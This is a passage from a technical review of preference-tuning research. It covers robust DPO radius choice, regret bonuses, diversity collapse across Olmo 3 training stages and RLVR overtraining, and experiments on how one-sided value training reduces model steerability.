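| regret, bonus shared across responses, growing δ | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| behaviour-supported policy optimisation | 0.96 | 2.83 |
| worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The simpler regret method did worse than ordinary GRPO, so the improvement depends on the details of the bonus. However, the formula as written gives almost no bonus for long responses. The factor 1/π concentrates nearly all of w on the rarest response, and multiplying by that response's tiny probability then makes the bonus almost zero. For example, the rarest of the 16 responses might be 20 nats less likely than the most likely one, a gap of only 0.16 nats per token over 128 tokens. With δ = 40 or even 400, and rewards within a few units of each other, every bonus would then be below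 0.001, and training would be nearly identical to GRPO. Either the software computes the probabilities differently or something else explains the higher score.

Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to set the method's initial budget and to choose among settings, including 20 combinations for the strongest version. When they switched to a proxy that agreed with the gold model 95.2% of the time, the methods performed much more similarly because the proxy had less error to correct.

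### Choosing the radius

None of these methods can determine from the training data how much future users will differ from the people whose preferences it records. The Wasserstein approximation assumes a radius that shrinks like 1/√n as the dataset size n grows, which is reasonable protection against having too small a sample from one population. But collecting more comparisons in one country doesn't reduce the difference between its preferences and another country's.

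A developer who can guess the size of a change can convert it into a radius. In an earlier example, the share of users who want long answers rose from 40% to 70%. Covering that change requires a total variation radius of 0.3 or a KL radius of 0.18 nats. Mandal and colleagues' reward models worked at a total variation radius of 0.2 and had lost 11 points by 0.4, so even this simple change requires a radius close to where their training began to fail.

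The radius also admits every other change of the same size, and the adversary picks the most harmful one. If the hardest 20% of comparisons in the opening example are mislabelled, robust training gives them half its weight. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels among the main limitations of robust DPO. It adds that the distance between examples in a Wasserstein set may not match how similar people consider them. For example, inserting "not" into a response barely changes its text but can reverse its meaning.

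In practice, researchers choose the radius by trying several and comparing the results. Mandal and colleagues found that the best value was 0.2 for reward models, 0.1 for PPO and between 0.4 and 0.8 for DPO, but they chose these values using the same unfamiliar datasets on which they tested the methods. A developer with comparisons from the new population could choose the radius this way, but could also train on those comparisons directly.

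Robust training seems to reduce accuracy on familiar data only slightly at modest radii. In single runs by Mandal and colleagues, reward models were 76.5% accurate on such data with ordinary training, 76.4% at ρ = 0.2 and 75.4% at ρ = 1.0. When the researchers left one source of comparisons out of the training data, however, the drop at ρ = 1.0 was 4.7 points.

### Simulated changes and real users

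Xu and colleagues tested changed preferences with simulated users, using reward models to generate the labels and changing the weight given to each quality to represent a new population. This makes the size of the change easy to control, but real populations can also differ in what they count as helpful or coherent, and a fixed reward model can't represent that.

Mandal and colleagues' datasets are more realistic, but they differ from the training data in prompts, responses and raters at once. The training data also included comparisons from sources closely related to the tests. When the researchers removed a large set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, a radius of 0.2 raised accuracy on HHH Alignment from 78.2% to 80.6% but lowered it on MT-Bench from 75.8% to 74.4%. Neither study trained on comparisons from one identified group of people and tested on another.

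The three method papers also evaluate their models with rewards, accuracy and benchmark scores, none of which measures the diversity of responses. In theory, KL DPO should make majorities less dominant, and the regret rule should divide probability between responses with similar scores. But if 20% of raters prefer an answer, a model trained with a KL radius of 0.1, and with the β of 0.01 that Xu and colleagues used for their Llama models, would still give that answer less than once in a billion billion responses. Reweighting prompts does not necessarily add variety, because a policy can do well on every kind of prompt while giving only one answer to each.

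## Measured effects on diversity, generalisation and steerability

Several studies have consistently found that fine-tuned models give less varied answers, but the cause is harder to establish. Showing that a constraint such as the KL penalty caused a change requires varying the constraint while keeping the data, training method and length of training the same. Most of the comparisons below change several of these at once.

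### Generalisation and diversity in RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model, and RLHF, using LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters. One set of models learned to summarise Reddit posts and was also tested on news articles. Another set, from an earlier project called AlpacaFarm, followed instructions and was tested on instructions like those in training, instructions from other datasets, and instructions with several steps.

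GPT-4 judged RLHF outputs better than supervised ones on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. RLHF generalised better, particularly when test prompts differed more from training prompts. To measure diversity, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and compared their wording, meaning and logical consistency. RLHF responses to the same prompt were much less varied than supervised ones. On some measures, RLHF responses to different prompts were also more alike, though this loss of diversity was smaller.

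Kirk and colleagues concluded that current methods trade diversity for generalisation. Their main comparison can't show how much of this is due to the KL penalty, because every RLHF model used the same penalty weight (β = 0.05) and, unlike the supervised model, had also been trained further with a reward model. The supervised AlpacaFarm model had learned from answers written by a single OpenAI model, so it may have lost variety before reinforcement learning began, and the comparison would not measure that loss.

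*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested generalisation on summarisation and question answering, comparing five preference objectives and several ways of adapting models to a new domain. The objectives differed consistently in how well they generalised, but the same researchers wrote in a later paper that the adaptation strategy mattered more. Pseudo-labelling, in which a model generates the training labels for the new domain, substantially reduced the loss of performance there.

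### Diversity after each stage of training

That later paper, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measures diversity from the pretrained model onwards. It covers 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released checkpoints from every stage. One is the pretrained model, and the others belong to three lines:

- Think writes out its reasoning before answering. It learned from 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then went through DPO and RLVR.
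- Instruct answers directly. Its supervised training started from Think's supervised checkpoint and used 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. DPO and RLVR followed.
- RL-Zero consists of six models that went straight from pretraining to RLVR.

The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They removed any written reasoning and measured the average distance in meaning between the final answers. The table gives this distance as a share of the pretrained model's.

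| Line | After supervised training | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity before any preference training. Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think checkpoint and restored some diversity, raising it from 38% to 62%. The researchers attribute the difference to the data, since answers from two related teachers are less varied than answers from many sources. This is plausible, but the two supervised stages also had different starting points and answer formats, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

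The models lost variety in meaning while often gaining variety in wording. On a story-writing task, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across all tasks, the effective number of different responses among 16, as measured by the Vendi Score, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Quality improved, and a language-model judge preferred Think's stories to the pretrained model's in 97% of comparisons.

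DPO reduced diversity by 23 percentage points in Instruct but only 4 in Think, perhaps because Think had little diversity left before DPO. RLVR then raised diversity slightly in Think and lowered it slightly in Instruct, although both lines used the same algorithm with no KL penalty. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can partly reverse the loss of diversity from DPO. But they had no matching run with a penalty, so Think's small recovery can't be attributed to omitting the penalty.

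### Why the RL-only models stayed diverse

The same problem affects the 93% figure for RL-Zero. The RL-Zero models were trained without a KL penalty, but so were Think and Instruct in their RLVR stages, which ended at 38% and 34%. Unlike Think and Instruct, the RL-Zero models skipped supervised training and DPO.

The RL-Zero models also learned much less than Instruct and Think. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, they got between 50% and 61% of answers right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The judge rated their stories about level with the pretrained model's. A model that has barely changed will keep most of its original variety, so the variety the RL-Zero models kept is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model much better without reducing its variety.

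One RL-Zero model, which trained for longer on programming, is a better test because reinforcement learning did teach it a new skill. Its first-attempt success rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rose from the pretrained model's 1.6% to 66.5%. Its responses as a whole stayed as varied as before, but its correct programs became more similar in meaning. The average distance between them fell from 0.168 to 0.124, almost the same as Think's 0.126. The structural diversity of its programs fell less, from 0.59 to 0.58, compared with 0.53 for Think.

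### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

A model can become less varied by making fewer mistakes, since there are many ways to be wrong. Measuring diversity over all 16 responses and again over only the correct ones separates this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers. On GSM8K, the average distance between all responses fell by 0.121, from 0.172 in the pretrained model to 0.051 in Think. Between correct responses it fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050, so about 70% of the drop remains after removing the wrong answers.

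The researchers put the remaining share at 83% on an instruction-following test, 57% to 64% on three mathematics tasks, 38% on the programming benchmark MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval. The figures in the middle of this range are uncertain. For MBPP, the averages in the paper's tables imply about 65% for Think.

The HumanEval figure is also fragile. The pretrained model solved only 14% of the problems within 16 attempts, so its score for correct programs is based on at most 23 problems, while Think's score covers nearly the whole benchmark. This could skew the comparison, because easy problems may allow less variety than hard ones.

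Counting only high-quality outputs can reverse which models appear more diverse. According to the Olmo researchers, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference-tuned models are more diverse than others under this filter. The preference-tuned models could still be less diverse across all their outputs, because a model that rarely produces a good answer has few answers left to compare after filtering.

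Narrow models gain less from repeated attempts. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pretrained model's GSM8K score by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, though Think had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning switched off, which both scored about 49% on algebra. Voting added 15 points to the RL-Zero model's score and 7 to Think's. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were also twice as varied, but this may not explain its larger gain. Voting counts only final answers, so it works best when the wrong answers are scattered, regardless of how differently the correct solutions are written.

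### Value-laden prompts

Some of the largest losses of diversity were in answers to prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models, many about values and controversial subjects. Think and Instruct each kept 22% of the pretrained model's diversity, while RL-Zero kept 95%. The judge still preferred Think's and Instruct's answers to the pretrained model's more than 90% of the time.

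These scores don't show which views disappeared, because a similarity model can miss differences in viewpoint. A separate test for contradictions gave a different result. Its score is 1 when support and contradiction between responses balance, and higher when contradictions dominate. The pretrained model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95, so Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed. The researchers could not tell whether Think was expressing different positions or being inconsistent.

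Diversity fell by a similar amount on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Because these questions have factual answers, a narrower range of responses need not exclude anyone's values. The researchers argue that collapse makes errors worse on this test, citing the fall in accuracy under majority voting. But voting also lowered accuracy for the pretrained model, from 10.0% to 8.6%, and the largest drop, from 12.2% to 8.2%, was in one of the diverse RL-Zero models. Voting fails whenever the most common answer is wrong, even if the other answers vary widely.

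#### Switching off the reasoning

The researchers also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning, to check whether the format itself caused the narrowing. They report that diversity hardly changed on most tasks and did not recover on any, but summaries are an exception. Think's diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the pretrained model's 0.353, and it also rose on summaries of two sets of news articles.

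Switching off the reasoning increased variety but made the summaries much worse. Think's win rate against reference summaries fell from 38% to 13% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% on one of the news sets. This makes it a poor way to recover useful variety, but the increase does suggest that the claim that all the narrowing is fixed in the model's weights is too strong.

### Training on problems already solved

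The length of training also matters. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@1 (accuracy on a single attempt) rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth pass and the twentieth, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

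Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to training on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts on average, its pass@256 (the probability of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts) is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate probability on the solutions the model samples most often. By the end of training, problems with at least seven correct attempts out of eight made up 64% of the training weight, up from 16%.

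They go further and argue that one correct attempt in eight is enough to treat a problem as solved. This overstates what one success shows. If a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, it has a 4% chance of producing a correct attempt among eight, but its pass@256 is only 72%, so training on the problem could still help.

When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no correct attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with higher success rates lowered it, and the decline grew with the success rate. Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, estimates how much each problem can still add to pass@k and uses these estimates to direct training. It improved average pass@k over a wide range of k.

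These results also complicate the claim that RLVR teaches models nothing new. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, though more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. Some of these changes could be due to chance. If a model solves a problem 0.3% of the time, exactly one of two separate sets of 256 attempts will include a correct solution in about half of cases.

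The comparison between passes varies only the length of training, so it is better evidence about early stopping than the Olmo comparison is about the KL penalty. It doesn't show whether a penalty would have prevented the decline. The earlier method that applies a forward-KL penalty to mastered prompts addresses the same problem, but it uses a much higher threshold for treating a prompt as mastered.

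### Training towards one side of a value

A model that usually gives one view can still serve users who hold another if it gives their view when asked. Dierking and colleagues, whose method for matching a target mix of viewpoints was described earlier, tested whether one-sided training damages this ability. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that represent opposite ends of one of six cultural values. For example, a question about attitudes to uncertainty asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

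For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, which made 12 runs per setting. They trained on about half the questions and tested on the rest. The test set included every question about work or family, so that they could check whether the effects spread to new subjects. They used supervised training on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF only on Llama-3.1.

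The tests measured a model's default, its steerability and its recognition of the two sides. The default is the side the model chooses when the prompt asks for neither. The model is steerable on a question if it chooses each side when told to, and it recognises the two sides if it can pick out the answer that matches a description of each. The researchers also asked the model to answer in its own words, and a language model rated those answers from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages for Llama, and its last column shows the effect of a later repair.

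| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-text default (4 = balanced, 7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-text steering (7 = follows fully) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

After training, Llama chose the trained side on multiple-choice questions almost regardless of its instructions. The result was nearly identical for questions about work and family, which it was not trained on. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma showed the same pattern.

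The loss was much smaller in free text. When Llama was told to argue for the side that training opposed, its average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, still on the requested side of the midpoint. The training used only multiple-choice questions and never included instructions to take a side, so the model may have learned to pick one kind of option regardless of the rest of the prompt. The near-total failure on multiple choice therefore overstates how much of the opposing view was lost.

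### The effect of weaker regularisation

Dierking and colleagues also varied β (reported as its inverse), which makes this the most direct test here of a KL constraint. After DPO, GPT-4.1 mini favoured the trained side almost completely at every β. But it stayed steerable on more than 80% of questions at β = 2, compared with fewer than 25% at β = 0.05. The data, method and number of training steps were the same, so the difference comes from β.

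The difference between large and small β may still be in how fast the policy changes rather than in where training ends. The preference labels were unanimous, so DPO's loss keeps falling as the policy moves further towards the preferred answer, whatever the value of β. At β = 2 the loss drops to about 0.02 once the policy has shifted the log odds by 2 nats, and the gradient is small after that. At β = 0.05 the same drop takes 80 nats. A larger β preserved steerability over three passes through the data, but a longer run could still reduce it. A value of 2 is also far above the 0.01 to 0.1 that Slocum and colleagues describe as usual.

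RLHF gave less consistent results. In multiple choice, Llama's steerability fell faster when β was smaller, as with DPO. In free text, the default also moved further towards the rewarded side as β fell, from 4.42 at β = 0.2 to 6.16 at β = 0.001. But the more strongly regularised model was harder to steer in free text, with final scores of 4.31 at β = 0.1 and 5.38 at β = 0.001. Early in training, the models at every β had scored about 6, which suggests that the length of training mattered more than β.

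The conflict may come from how these runs applied the penalty. To avoid sampling, the researchers calculated the reward and the KL divergence using only the relative probabilities of the two supplied answers. Suppose the reference model gives the two answers probabilities of 30% and 20%, and training reduces them to 3% and 2%. Their ratio hasn't changed, so the penalty is zero, even though the model now writes something else 95% of the time.

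Before training, Llama put more than 90% of its next-token probability on the two answer letters. The final models trained at β = 0.1 put 13% on them, and the judge rejected 31% of their free-text answers as malformed. The penalty kept the choice between the two options close to the reference model's but did not constrain the rest of the model's behaviour. An ordinary KL penalty on whole responses would have restricted those other changes, so the free-text results are weak evidence of how such a penalty affects steerability.

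#### Raters who disagree

The RLHF runs also tested how majorities in preference data affect a model's default. In some runs, the researchers reversed the preference on a random 25% or 45% of training questions. At β = 0.001, the policy chose the majority side on 93% of test questions when 25% of the preferences were reversed, about as often as when none were (92%). When 45% were reversed, it chose the majority side on 70%.

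This agrees with the earlier prediction that a weak penalty turns a majority into near-unanimity, but the reward gaps are smaller than the theory predicts. A reward model that reproduced a 75/25 split exactly would score the two answers 1.10 units apart. The median gaps here were between 0.03 and 0.26 for that split, and at most 0.01 for the 55/45 split, where the theory predicts 0.20. Each reward model was trained for only six or seven steps, which probably left its scores close together. With gaps that small, narrow majorities are amplified less at a given β than the formula implies for a fully fitted reward model.

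### Can't or won't

A model might fail to take the opposing side because it can no longer identify the answer that side would give, or because it can identify the answer but doesn't give it. Dierking and colleagues used the recognition test to distinguish these causes. Recognition and steerability usually fell together, and recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. The team concludes that refusal accounts for only a small share of the loss of steerability.

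The test can't fully support that conclusion, because it offers the same two answers in the same format as the steering test. A model that has learned always to choose the trained side would fail both tests, even if it could still tell the sides apart. Before training, Llama could also follow a side without recognising it. It followed both sides on 88% of questions but recognised both on only 76%, so on at least 12% of questions it could follow a side that it didn't recognise.

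The repair also suggests that the model had kept much of what it needed to be steerable. The researchers took the one-sided Llama models and trained them only to identify which answer matched each side. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% after a few updates. In most runs the model kept its trained default, but in one run it chose the trained side by default on only 35% of questions, and in another it gave valid free-text answers only 21% of the time. The recognition prompts closely resemble the steering prompts, so part of the improvement may come from practice with similar wording.

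The repair does not help users who state no view. Each setting was also run only once per value and side, so the variation between random seeds is unknown.

A second experiment used real disagreements from Pew Research Center surveys. The researchers trained Llama towards the majority position of one of two opposed groups, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. On political questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31% even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so lost recognition probably does not explain all of the lost steerability. Recognition training again helped, raising steerability to 66%, above its level before any training. The model still gave the trained group's answer by default on 90% of questions.
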